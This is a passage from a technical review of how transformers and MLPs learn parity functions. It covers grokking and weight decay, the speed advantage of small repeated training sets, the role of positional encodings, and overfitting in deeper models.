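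After 25 further steps, the models with new strings had about five fewer patterns than the models with repeats, and their accuracy was 4 percentage points lower. The remaining patterns came measurably closer to the correct one by step 200, and accuracy was measurably better by step 400.

So the models' answers became more orderly before they became more accurate, much as the encoder in *Two Speeds of Learning* improved before test accuracy did. At step 25, accuracy was about 1.5% both on the added strings and on strings the models never trained on, and the two later rose together, so this was not grokking either.

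### The role of weight decay

Most experiments on grokking use weight decay. In its common form, each training step changes a weight w by the rule

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·gradient,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. While the training error is large, the gradient dominates. Once the model has fitted its labels, the gradient becomes very small, but the shrinking continues.

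With the hinge loss, for example, weight decay could undo memorisation. The loss is zero for any string classified correctly by a sufficient margin, so it may have no gradient after a perfect fit. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until some strings fall below that margin, and the gradient has to restore them. Weight decay removes less at each step from a solution that achieves the same margins with smaller weights, so such a solution can gradually replace the memorised one.

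Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency*, describe a competition between one part of the network that memorises quickly but needs large weights and another that learns the rule more slowly but needs smaller ones. This would also help to explain why the size of the training set matters, because memorising more strings takes larger weights, while the weights needed for the rule stay the same size.

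How much weight decay can shrink a weight depends on the learning rate η, the decay coefficient λ and the number of steps T. A weight that receives no gradient for T steps keeps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of its original value. The table gives this fraction for the whole of training, calculated from the published settings.

| Experiment | Shrinkage per step | Steps | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
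| MLP, three-bit parity, *Two Speeds of Learning* | 0.1% | 48,000 | Practically none |
| Transformer, three-bit parity, *Two Speeds of Learning* | 0.01% | 6,000 | 55% |
| Transformer, modular addition, *Two Speeds of Learning* | Up to 0.05% | 9,500 | About 9% |
| Transformer, running parity with 64 examples, Ma | 0.00002% | 4,000 | 99.9% |

In the MLP, training ran far longer than weight decay needed to remove unused weights. In the transformer on sparse parity, weight decay could only cut them by about half, which may be one reason grokking was less reliable there. In Ma's runs it had almost no effect. Those models kept producing memorised answers for 4,000 steps, but this doesn't show what stronger decay or much longer training would have done.

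Grokking can occur without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues observed it on modular addition with no weight decay, and the overall size of the weights increased while the model generalised. Learning parity also doesn't depend on strong decay when there is enough data. The transformer trained on 5,000 strings in *Two Speeds of Learning* had a tenth of the decay and learned without the delay.

Another proposal is that grokking results from starting weights that are too large, which weight decay then slowly reduces. *Two Speeds of Learning* re-examines one such case, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images with its starting weights multiplied by six. Early in training, even a new linear readout became less accurate, so the encoder was getting worse. Test accuracy ended at about 80%, although a much simpler method reaches nearly 98% on the full task. With ordinary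 starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. The sparse parity runs used ordinary starting weights, so their delay needs a different explanation.

Weight decay might hinder learning of full parity on long strings. It favours the rule only if the rule is the solution with the smaller weights. That is plausible for a parity of three bits, but it may not hold for a parity of 40 bits, because Hahn and Rofin's theorem requires large weights or strong magnification.

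### Differences between parity and modular arithmetic

Much of the theory of grokking comes from modular arithmetic, and there are several reasons to be careful when applying it to parity.

One difference between the tasks is how much of the input space the training set covers. The modular addition task in *Two Speeds of Learning* uses numbers from 0 to 112 and has only 6,328 possible inputs. The transformer trained on 60% of them, so it saw each number in about 67 different sums and could learn how that number affects the answer. In the sparse parity task, the 1,000 training strings cover about one billionth of the possible inputs.

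The tasks also differ in what the model has to learn. In modular addition, both numbers always matter, and the model has to learn how to represent and combine them. In sparse parity, each input is a single bit, and only three of the 40 positions matter. A theory of how a network develops a better representation of numbers does not explain how attention finds those three positions. Full parity is closer to modular addition in this respect, since every bit matters, but the transformers that failed on it at 40 bits struggled even to fit their training labels, which a model must do before it can grok.

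Ma's running parity task has the two features that distinguish modular addition from sparse parity. Its training set covers nearly half of the possible inputs, and every bit affects the final answer. Yet the models trained on 1,280 examples improved on training strings and new strings together, so these two features are not enough to produce grokking. Unlike the modular addition runs, Ma's used extremely weak weight decay and had extra supervision from shorter prefixes. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately on the same parity task.

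## Why a smaller training set can be learned faster

Transformers often reach a given accuracy with less computation by repeating a small training set than by training on a larger one. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) call this the small-versus-large gap. They measure computation as the number of steps times the batch size, so an example counts each time the model trains on it.

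### Convergence time on 40-bit strings

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues measured how many steps transformers need to learn the parity of four bits in a 40-bit string from training sets of 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 250,000 examples. For each size, they trained a two-layer model of width 128 from 100 different starting points, using batches of 500 strings.

Small training sets were enough for more than 75 of 100 runs to generalise in fewer than 20,000 steps. In 20,000 steps, a run goes through the smallest set 2,000 times but the largest only 40 times.

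All five training sets contain more than 1,000 examples, the size at which every model had overfitted. The convergence times cover only the 50 to 100 successful runs at each size, so they do not show whether failures became more common as the set grew.

### Training for a fixed number of steps

In 2026, Paren tested whether a large training set can be a disadvantage. Half of the bits are relevant, so an 18-bit string has 48,620 possible sets of nine relevant bits. Each model trained for up to 10,000 steps, with 256 strings per step. The table gives accuracies averaged over at least five runs.

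| Training examples | Passes through the set | 12 bits, test | 16 bits, test | 18 bits, training | 18 bits, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 100% | 90.2% | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 100% | 99.6% | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 97.5% | 73.6% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Fresh samples | – | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The transformer did best with 8,000 examples. At 18 bits, when trained on 2,400 examples, it memorised them but was close to chance on new strings. With 80,000, it learned nothing in the time allowed and was at chance even on the training strings.

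An average such as 75.7% probably means that about half the runs learned the rule, because partial knowledge of a parity hardly improves accuracy.

MLPs, by contrast, reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000, in the same number of steps. In one case Paren found, doubling the transformer's width, doubling the number of steps and using 30 times as many examples made the results worse. Tripling the transformer's learning rate did not change the overall pattern.

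Similar results exist for other tasks. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every model processed 600 million examples, counting repeats. Of 25 models that repeated a set of 50 million about 12 times, seven learned the task completely and another 15 reached at least 50% accuracy. None of the 30 models trained on fresh examples did better than chance. Models trained on sets of 10 million examples or fewer overfitted.

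In *Lower Diversity Accelerates Convergence for Regression*, Kotha (2024) found a similar optimum in the number of tasks. A transformer had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, and it learned a general method much faster when the rules came from a limited pool. With only 32 rules in the pool, it never learned the general method, and with 4,096 it learned no faster than with unlimited rules.

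### Training longer on larger sets

When the number of steps is fixed, the model also makes fewer passes through a larger set. Paren therefore ran a second series in which the number of steps was 1.25 times the number of examples, so the model saw each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | Steps | 18 bits, test | 20 bits, test | 22 bits, training | 22 bits, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
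| 2,400 | 3,000 | 49.4% | 51.1% | 83.1% | 49.5% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 70.5% | 59.8% | 82.2% | 50.6% |
| 24,000 | 30,000 | 61.0% | 50.3% | 90.4% | 59.7% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 70.4% | 87.6% | 60.0% |
| 240,000 | 300,000 | 100% | 100% | 77.1% | 70.2% |

With more training steps, the model trained on 80,000 examples went from complete failure to complete success at 18 bits, so the earlier failure was due to too few steps. The longest strings the model learned reliably also grew, from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000.

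Paren argues that some of the slowdown remains even with equal numbers of passes over the training set. At 22 bits, the model reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, although it trained for ten times as many steps on the larger set.

This is weaker evidence than the result for a fixed number of steps, because training accuracy includes memorised labels, and 240,000 labels are harder to memorise than 24,000. On new strings, accuracy was higher with the larger set, at 70.2% against 59.7%. If each figure is an average over five runs, the difference would be roughly two successful runs against one.

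The 24-bit results support Paren's argument more directly. Test accuracy was 59.4% with 24,000 examples and 49.9% with 240,000. But a single lucky run could explain the difference, since results in these experiments vary considerably by chance. Both series included a model trained on 8,000 examples for 10,000 steps, yet average test accuracy at 18 bits was 75.7% in one series and 70.5% in the other.

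### A clue from short strings

Paren attributes the slowdown to the diversity of the data, suggesting that it may weaken the gradient's signal relative to its noise. The 12-bit results point to a more specific cause. There are only 4,096 strings of that length, so a model trained on fresh samples for 10,000 steps sees each one about 625 times, yet its accuracy stays at 50%.

A fixed set of 80,000 random draws also almost certainly contains all 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and average test accuracy with that set was 97.5%. The model may have learned the rule or memorised every label, but it could have done either with fresh samples too.

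The fixed set differs from fresh samples mainly in being slightly uneven. Each string occurs about 20 times on average, but the count typically varies by a little over 20%, and the same strings stay over-represented throughout training. With fresh samples, the imbalances change from batch to batch and average out.

### How sampling bias can speed up learning

Liu and colleagues argue that this lasting unevenness, which they call sampling bias, makes small sets faster to learn. For example, in a random set of N examples, the label might have a chance correlation of about 1/√N with an untrained neuron's output.

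In a two-layer network, the output layer can use such a correlation by increasing its weights. The correlation carries no information about the parity, but the larger weights still help because the gradient for the input layer contains the output weights as a factor. The input layer, which has to find the relevant bits, therefore learns faster.

Repetition matters because it lets the bias of a fixed training set accumulate, whereas fresh samples have no lasting bias. With batches of 256 strings, the random noise in an average is about 0.06 per batch, while the lasting bias of a set of 8,000 examples is only about 0.01. The bias adds up at every step, but the noise grows more slowly, like the random walk during the plateau. For a set of N examples, their totals are equal after about N/256 steps, or one pass through the set. By this rough calculation, after 10,000 steps the bias has contributed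 about 18 times as much as the noise with 8,000 examples, and about 6 times as much with 80,000.

### The two-phase theorem

Liu and colleagues work this out mathematically for a parity of two bits and a much simplified feed-forward network, which has no attention. Each neuron computes

f(x) = ½ · a · (w·x)²,

where w contains one weight for each of the n bits and a is the output weight. The bits and the label y are +1 or −1, and the loss is minus the average of y·f(x). With learning rate η, one training step is

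a ← a + (η/2) · q, where q is the average of y·(w·x)²,

w ← w + η · a · Mw, rescaled to length 1.

M is a table whose entry for each pair of bits i and j is the average of y·xᵢ·xⱼ. Over all strings, this average is 1 when i and j are the two relevant bits and 0 for every other pair. Each step therefore strengthens the weights on the relevant bits relative to the rest, but only in proportion to a. In a network with h neurons, a starts at about 1/√h, so a wide network learns slowly at first.

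How fast a grows depends on q. Over all strings, q is twice the product of the two relevant weights, and for random weights this is of order 1/n. A sample of N strings adds a random term of order 1/√N, which is larger than the value over all strings if N is below n². For example, with 40 bits and 100 examples, q is typically about 0.05 over all strings, and the sample adds a term of about 0.17.

The theorem describes training in two phases:

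1. The network trains on a fixed random set of N examples, with N between n and n², until a reaches a chosen size a*. This takes at most about a*·√N/η steps.
2. It then trains on all possible strings until w is within a small error, set by ε, of the correct solution. This takes at most about (2/(η·a*)) · log(n/ε) steps.

A larger a* shortens the second phase, but there is a limit to how large it can be. While a grows, w also drifts towards accidental patterns in the small set. To keep this drift harmless, a* must stay below about (N·n)^(−1/4). With the best choice, the total number of steps is of order

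(N·n)^(1/4) · log(n/ε),

leaving out a smaller logarithmic factor. A set one sixteenth the size would halve this figure. The result holds with a constant probability, because the random term must also happen to push a in the right direction.

Liu and colleagues compare this with training on all strings from the start, for which their limit is of order √h · log(n/ε) steps. This limit is larger than the two-phase total when the width h is much larger than n².

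Both figures are upper limits, so the theorem does not prove that training on all strings is slower. The limit of √h treats a as fixed at its starting value, but the paper's lemmas imply that a also grows at a rate of at least order 1/n when training on all strings. If we include this growth, training on all strings takes at most on the order of √(n · log(n/ε)) steps at any width, which is no worse than the best two-phase limit. The theorem shows how sampling bias can enlarge the output layer, but the evidence that this saves time has to come from experiments.

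### Training first on random labels

If larger output weights cause the benefit, the first-phase labels should not need to be correct. Liu and colleagues prove that the random term in q is still of order 1/√N when a coin toss decides each label.

The proposed mechanism was tested by training MLPs on a small set with random labels, then switching to a large set with true labels. The networks learned parity much faster this way than when trained on the large set from the start. The ratio of output weights to input weights also grew faster, by about as much as with a small set of correct labels. Both effects depended on the size of the set but not on its labels. Because random labels cannot have taught the network anything about the relevant bits, these results are strong evidence for the mechanism in MLPs.

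Liu and colleagues ran the test on transformers with modular addition but not with parity. Using random labels for the first 20% of training again sped up learning. No one has tested whether random labels would also help a transformer find the relevant bits of a parity.

### Changing the scale of attention

Adjusting the layers directly is another way to test the mechanism. In an MLP learning a parity of six bits among 20, Liu and colleagues removed the gap by starting with smaller weights in the first layer and larger ones in the others. Giving the input layer a much higher learning rate than the output layer also greatly reduced it. Small training sets worked over a wider range of settings, so they partly replace careful tuning.

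In transformers, the researchers changed the two matrices that determine attention scores. One produces a query vector for the position that receives information, and the other produces a key vector for each position it could attend to. Each score depends on the product of a query and a key, so multiplying both matrices by eight multiplies every score by 64.

The model had two layers and again learned a parity of six bits among 20. The table gives the settings that worked best.

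| Training data | Learning rate for queries and keys, relative to the best general rate | Starting size of query and key matrices, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 3.6 times | 8 times |
| Small set, 100 passes | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| Set enlarged in six phases | 1.25 times | No change |

These changes helped fresh-sample training most, which narrowed the gap. This suggests that attention scores are normally too small at the start and that repeated data helps compensate. It also fits the earlier evidence that finding the relevant positions is the slow part of the plateau.

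Normalising the query and key vectors, now a common technique for stabilising training, almost eliminated the gap on parity. But it made the six-phase runs worse because they overfitted, and it slowed learning on modular addition.

The queries and keys are only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained most of the transformer on the six-phase schedule but updated selected matrices with fresh samples. When only one matrix received fresh samples, learning suffered most if it was the value matrix, which produces the vectors that attention averages. The harm was mild for the query or key matrix alone, but large for both together.

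*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) describes a similar sequence on a regression task. Repeating examples speeds up the learning of the feed-forward weights first, and attention to the relevant tokens then rises earlier. The benefit also appears on data without repetition.

The results with AdamW are harder to reconcile with the theory. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, should make up for differences in scale between layers, and in MLPs it did close the gap. But all the transformers were trained with AdamW too, and their gap remained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete and probably has to consider the architecture.

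This difference may explain why only the transformers in Paren's experiments did worse with larger training sets. Paren trained the MLPs with Adam, which should remove most of the gap for them.

### Explanations that do not fit

A smaller training set can be learned in fewer steps even when the model doesn't see each example more often per step. In full-batch training, every step uses the whole training set, so each example appears once per step whatever the size of the set. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer MLP this way on a parity of six bits among 20. It took 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible strings. The smaller set reduced computation far more than it reduced steps, because the model processed about 25 million strings instead of more than two billion.

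Full-batch training also has no batch-to-batch noise, so less noise in the gradient cannot explain the result either. Liu and colleagues found the gap in transformers too, with parities of six and ten bits in ten-bit strings. The ten-bit parity depends on every bit, so the benefit is not limited to finding a few hidden positions.

Training on all strings also has an advantage, because the exact gradient contains the Fourier gap without noise. But using that gap immediately would take a learning rate of order nᵏ, which is 64 million for k = 6 bits among n = 20. Liu and colleagues saw no clear speed-up when they raised the learning rate.

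In the statistical query model, a learner that uses the same batch twice can obtain more general averages than the correlation between the label and some function of the string. This makes some problems with continuous inputs easier, but it cannot explain the gap for parity, for which both kinds of query have the same lower bounds.

Small samples also contain slightly unequal numbers of ones and zeros at each position. As the four-bit example showed, a single relevant bit correlates with the label if the bits are biased. But this correlation is tiny for larger parities. With N = 16,384 examples and k = 6 relevant bits, it is of order N^(−k/2), or about 2 × 10⁻¹³, while the sampling bias that enlarges the output layer is about 0.008.

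Liu and colleagues checked this in two ways. They balanced the small sets so that every bit had an average of zero, and the gap persisted in both MLPs and transformers. They also trained on fresh samples with deliberately biased bits. This helped, but it matched the small set only when the bits were as uneven as in a sample of about 32 strings or fewer, which is far smaller than the actual training set.

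These tests rule out each explanation as the main cause in the settings that Liu and colleagues studied. Gradient noise could still contribute in Paren's experiments, which used a single batch size and no full-batch runs.

### Why the gap grows with depth

In a network with several layers, the gradient for one layer is multiplied by the weights of the others. In a simple stack without shortcuts between layers, if the weights in all the other layers grow by 10%, the gradient for the first layer grows by 10% in a two-layer network but by 61% in a six-layer one. A small imbalance therefore matters more in a deep network, and so does a small training set's ability to correct it.

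Liu and colleagues found that the gap widened with depth in both MLPs and transformers. The transformers had two to eight layers and learned the parity of six bits out of ten. The calculation applies less exactly to transformers, because each layer adds its output to the previous vector instead of replacing it.

Greater width narrowed the gap. The researchers suggest that very wide networks rely more on their initial features, so there is less feature learning to speed up. The gap was wider for harder tasks. In transformers, for example, it was wider with six relevant bits among 20 than with six among ten.

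### Starting small and enlarging the set

A small set speeds up optimisation, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples the model needs or raise the best accuracy it can reach. After more than a thousand passes over 2,400 examples of the 18-bit task, Paren's models had only memorised them. Larger sets let the transformer learn a wider range of parities when Paren allowed more steps for them.

Liu and colleagues observed the same trade-off on a task with continuous inputs, where a smaller set gave faster progress at first but a worse final result. The most useful size is therefore large enough to determine the rule for that model, but small enough that training is not too slow.

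Changing the training set size during training can avoid having to choose a single size. Paren trained a transformer on 8,000 examples for the first 10%, 50% or 90% of its 10,000 steps and then on the full set of 80,000. Switching after 90% of the steps worked best.

Liu and colleagues trained a model on parity in six phases. The first set contained 0.1% as many examples as a run with fresh samples would use, and the last contained 10%. The model made 100 passes through the first set and only four through the last, so the total computation was the same as with fresh samples. It learned much faster than with fresh samples, and the speedup was larger than with a single small set. An automatic version, which moved to the next set when training accuracy reached 75% or after 50 passes, worked about as well.

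On modular multiplication, Charton and Kempe mixed 25 million examples repeated 18 times each with 150 million examples used once, and accuracy reached 92%. Their method worked only if each batch contained both repeated and new examples, whereas the schedules for parity use one set at a time. Choosing the repeated examples carefully worked no better than picking them at random.

These methods start with a random subset of the training set, whereas an ordinary curriculum starts with easier examples. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove that a curriculum can reduce the number of training steps needed to learn parity when the data mix sparse strings with dense ones. Sparse strings are easier because their bits are biased. The strings in a random subset are no easier than those in the full set, so any benefit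 from starting with the subset must come from its size and from repetition.

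## What positional encodings change

Positional encoding may also affect whether a model generalises late on a training set of a given size. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers with two kinds of positional encoding on the parity of four bits among 40. Models learned the task with both, but they generalised late at different training set sizes.

### Why sparse parity needs positions

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) explains that attention by itself ignores order, so a transformer without positional encodings gives the same output when the symbols in a string are reordered. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes two common remedies, positional encodings and masks that hide some tokens from others. Without either, a model's output on bit strings of a fixed length depends only on the number of ones.

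In the four-bit example where bits 1 and 2 are relevant, such a model can do no better than predict the more common label for each count.

| Number of ones | Strings | Label 0 | Label 1 | Most the model can get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The model gets 10 of the 16 strings right, or 62.5%.

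On longer strings this advantage almost disappears. Reordering the bits can turn any set of four relevant positions into any other without changing the model's output, so the output has the same correlation with each of the 91,390 possible four-bit parities of a 40-bit string. The squares of these correlations add up to at most 1, so each correlation is at most 1/√91,390, or about 0.0033. Accuracy is half of 1 plus the correlation, so it is at most about 50.2%. Going through every count, as in the table, gives an exact maximum of about 50.1%. On 10,000 validation strings, the accuracy of guessing varies by about half a percentage point, so a model that reached this maximum would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

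### Full parity needs only the count

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) calls full parity a counting property, meaning that reordering a string never changes its label. The number of ones is enough to determine the label, so one might expect a model not to need positional encodings.

In practice, encodings still help. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that transformers with encodings could fit their training data on full parity, while those without encodings failed. One reason for this failure, when strings vary in length, is that attention provides the share of ones rather than their number. The strings 10 and 1100 have the same share of ones but different parities. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) shows that a model of any size without encodings cannot recognise parity, even on very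 short strings, because it cannot tell whether a string of only ones has an even or odd number of them.

That argument compares strings of different lengths. At a fixed length of 40, the share of 1s determines their count, but the model still has to compute whether that count is odd or even. Chiang and Cholak use positional encodings for this step in their hand-built solution.

Changing the positional encoding has not been enough to make trained transformers learn a general rule for parity. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), transformers failed to generalise full parity to strings longer than those in training with any of the encodings tested.

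### Learned and fixed encodings in the 2022 comparison

Bhattamishra and colleagues call their two encodings "learnable" and "absolute". A learnable encoding has a separate vector for each position, which training adjusts like any other weight. They never define "absolute", a term that normally covers learnable encodings too. They most likely mean the fixed encoding of the original transformer, which represents each position with sines and cosines of different wavelengths, since they built their code on Alexander Rush's *The Annotated Transformer*, which uses that encoding.

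Models with the fixed encoding showed delayed generalisation on training sets of various sizes, including one of 30,000 examples, while models with learned encodings showed it reliably only on small sets, such as those with 5,000 examples. In both cases, the delay counts as grokking only in the loose sense.

The reliability of this contrast is hard to judge. The appendix shows training curves for both cases and describes the delays as reliable or robust, but it doesn't give the number of runs. It also doesn't establish that the models being compared had the same depth, width and learning rate, all of which the researchers tuned. The experiment with 100 starting points for each training set size cannot settle the question, because the paper doesn't report which encoding those models used.

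Learned positional encodings probably don't explain why transformers did better than LSTMs on this task. Transformers also generalised with the fixed encoding, and LSTMs given learned positional encodings still memorised their training examples and failed on new strings. On 20-bit strings, LSTMs learned a four-bit parity even without encodings, so a lack of positional information is unlikely to be why they failed at 40 bits.

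### Possible reasons for the difference in timing

Generalisation is delayed when a model memorises the training labels faster than it finds the relevant bits. The fixed encoding could therefore have sped up memorisation or slowed the search for those bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested neither possibility, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The fixed encoding may make it harder to single out one position, because nearby positions have similar vectors. At a width of 128, the standard formula gives adjacent positions a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Positions 20 places apart still have a similarity of about 0.6. Learned encodings usually start as independent random vectors, whose similarity at this width is typically about 0.09 in magnitude. A model with the fixed encoding that starts to attend to a relevant bit may therefore also attend to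 its irrelevant neighbours at first.

Learned encodings also let training change the vector of one relevant position without changing the others, much as it can change an MLP's separate weight for each bit. With a fixed encoding, training has to pick out the relevant positions by changing query and key matrices that all positions share.

The starting size of learned encodings could matter too. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues tested this in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (2024), using a puzzle similar to a four-by-four sudoku. The versions of their model differed only in the standard deviation of the random numbers used to initialise the learned encodings. They trained each version on 8,000 puzzles with 15 random seeds, presenting the grid as a sequence of 16 tokens.

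| Encoding | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Learned, starting standard deviation 0.2 | 96% |
| Learned, starting standard deviation 1 | 89% |
| Learned, starting standard deviation 2 | 38% |
| Fixed, numbering the 16 tokens in a row | 78% |
| Fixed, giving each token's row and column | 98% |

Training converged at every starting size, so the models with large starting values had fitted the training puzzles without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Ito and colleagues interpret this as the same "lazy" regime that appears in Kumar and colleagues' explanation of grokking. But accuracy was slightly lower at a starting size of 0.1 than at 0.2. Ito and colleagues attribute this to the Adam optimiser, because plain gradient descent generalised better at very small starting sizes.

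Bhattamishra and colleagues used PyTorch, where the default standard deviation for the encodings' starting values is 1. They report using this default for their untrained models and may have used it for the trained ones too. If so, the large starting values may have encouraged memorisation and contributed to the delays on small training sets, much as large starting weights did in the digit-recognition case that *Two Speeds of Learning* re-examines.

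Starting size explains the delays with the fixed encoding less convincingly, because that encoding's entries have a typical size of about 0.7, which is smaller than the default for learned ones. The results with the two fixed encodings in the puzzle experiment fit better with the hypothesis about neighbouring positions. Numbering the grid's tokens in a single sequence gives similar vectors to the end of one row and the start of the next, although they are far apart in the grid. In a sparse parity, the relevant positions are random, so similarity between neighbours is never useful.

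Ito and colleagues measured final accuracy, not how long models took to generalise. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) describes a method that trains a small network on the task, then copies its embedding, the layer that turns inputs into vectors, into a larger model. In experiments on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, the larger model then generalised without the delay, even when the small network had generalised late. The benefit depended on the small network having already learned the rule. A better input representation can therefore remove the delay, but the experiments do not separate the effect of positional encodings from that of the rest of the representation.

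### When the relevant bits move

Bhattamishra and colleagues' variant of sparse parity adds a meaningless third symbol, written 2. The label is the sparse parity of the string left after removing every 2. For example, 2102202221 and 12002212 both reduce to 1001. If the first and third bits are relevant, both strings have label 1, but the third bit is at position 6 in the longer string and position 4 in the shorter one.

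With five relevant bits, transformers did better than LSTMs only when the strings varied very little in length. Transformers seemed to generalise well only if they had both positional encodings and a causal mask, which limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. They did notably worse with positional encodings alone, whether fixed or learned. The paper gives no accuracies for this comparison.

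A likely reason is that the model has to count how many real bits come before each one. In the longer example, a causal mask limits position 6 to the first six symbols. Uniform attention over them gives the share of real bits, which is one half. The positional encoding supplies the number 6, and half of 6 is 3, so this is the third real bit. Without the mask, uniform attention would average over the whole string, and the model would first have to learn to ignore everything to the right.

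### Inferring position from a causal mask

A causal mask can provide some positional information by itself. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that the mask makes a model's output depend on token order, and traces this information to the similarity of nearby tokens' vectors.

*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) limits the claim that positional encodings are nonessential to models with several layers. If a one-layer model predicts the label from a final token that carries no bit, that token attends to the whole string and still receives an average that ignores order. A second layer can use vectors that already differ by position. For example, if the string begins with a special start token, uniform attention in the first layer gives that token a weight of 1/2 at the first bit,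 1/3 at the second and 1/41 at the fortieth. The second layer can use these weights to determine each bit's position.

The signal weakens along the string. The weights at the first two bits differ by 0.17, but at the last two of 40 bits by only 0.0006, which may make relevant bits near the end harder to find. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found a similar asymmetry on another task. When the training data favoured positions at both ends of the sequence, models with positional encodings learned to favour both ends, but a causal model without them learned to favour only the beginning. The paper concludes that the causal mask biases models towards early positions and does not fully replace positional encodings.

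Other results are more favourable to models without positional encodings. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained eight-layer causal models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. They compared models without encodings to models with two encodings that depend on the distance between tokens. Rotary encodings rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi lowers attention scores as distance increases. All three models did well at the delays used in training, but the model without encodings did best at new delays. Nevermann and Gros conclude that causal transformers can learn to represent relative positions by themselves.

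Unlike copying at a distance, sparse parity requires the model to recognise particular positions in the string. The sudoku-like puzzle does too, and the causal model without positional encodings failed on it. It reached only 56% accuracy on the training puzzles and 31% on new ones, while guessing among the four symbols would give 25%.

### Rotary and relative encodings on sparse parity

No one appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison with rotary or relative encodings. The nearest equivalent is in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, where Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained causal transformers on parities of two and three relevant bits with nine encoding schemes, including no encoding, fixed sinusoidal, rotary and several relative encodings. But they used these schemes to test whether models trained on strings of 8 to 32 bits could handle strings of up to 256 bits. Some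 could, but only with certain encodings.

Longer strings make relative encodings harder to use for this task. At a fixed length, the distance from the last token identifies each bit, so relative positions are enough. Altabaa and colleagues kept the relevant bits at fixed positions from the start of the string, so their distance from the end changed with the string's length.

The tests at a single length used only rotary encodings. A four-layer model learned parities of two bits in strings of up to 256 bits, but from 64 bits upwards at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. These runs lasted only 2,048 steps, so longer training might have helped. Full parity was harder still. With 65,536 training examples of eight-bit strings, training accuracy was only 50% to 59%, even though only 256 such strings exist.

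Altabaa and colleagues did not test learned encodings of the kind used in 2022. They also did not compare the times at which training and validation accuracy rose under different encodings, so they did not test the difference in timing.

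## Overfitting from depth and from noise

Depth may also affect whether a transformer learns a sparse parity or only memorises its examples. When Bhattamishra and colleagues tested models on the parity of four bits among 40, every model failed with 1,000 training examples. With 5,000 to 10,000 examples, transformers with up to six layers generalised well, but those with more than eight layers overfitted in several runs.

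The paper describes this result in only a few sentences and does not report how many deep models the researchers trained, what share of them overfitted, or whether they had the same width and learning rate as the shallow models. The published search over settings covered one to six layers, so the deep models may have been trained with settings that suited shallow ones.

The overfitting may also have been temporary. With 5,000 examples, even successful models generalised late. If this delay lasts longer in deep models, a run that ended too early would look like a permanent failure.

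### Sensitivity in deeper models

Extra layers might weaken a transformer's preference for low-sensitivity functions. LSTMs that memorised sparse parities learned functions far more sensitive than the target, so a model with a weaker preference might memorise more easily.

Random transformers give this idea some support. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew transformer weights uniformly at random and found that functions of higher sensitivity became more common as they added layers.

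The theory of Kövér and colleagues also leaves more room for sensitivity in deep models. Layer normalisation can magnify the effect of a flipped bit, and the limits for the individual layers multiply. With a stabilising constant ε, the total magnification over L layers is at most

(1 + 1/√ε)ᴸ.

PyTorch's default ε is 0.00001, which allows a factor of about 317 per layer, or 100,000 for two layers and 10³⁰ for twelve. For models without ε, the guaranteed number of strings with sensitivity 0 falls with depth. At a width of 128, the exponent in that guarantee drops from 26.75 with two layers to 5.6 with six and 0.3 with twelve. From 13 layers on, it is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. These are only limits, so they do not show that deep transformers are actually more sensitive.

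The measured effect of depth on sensitivity looks too small to explain the overfitting. Even random transformers with 12 layers computed much less sensitive functions than recurrent networks with one layer. Sensitivity also fell as transformers became wider. If sensitivity causes the overfitting, wider deep models should overfit less, but none of the parity experiments tests this.

### Memorisation and the search for the relevant bits

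A deeper model also has more weights for storing labels, but shallow models already have more than enough. A transformer layer of width 128 has about 200,000 weights if its feed-forward block is four times as wide as the model, as is common. A two-layer transformer of this width has about 80 weights for every label in a training set of 5,000 examples.

Depth could still matter if it speeds up memorisation more than it speeds up the search for the relevant bits. This is plausible because a single layer can represent a sparse parity, so more layers are not needed for the rule but can help to fit individual labels. Nobody appears to have measured how fast transformers of different depths memorise parity labels.

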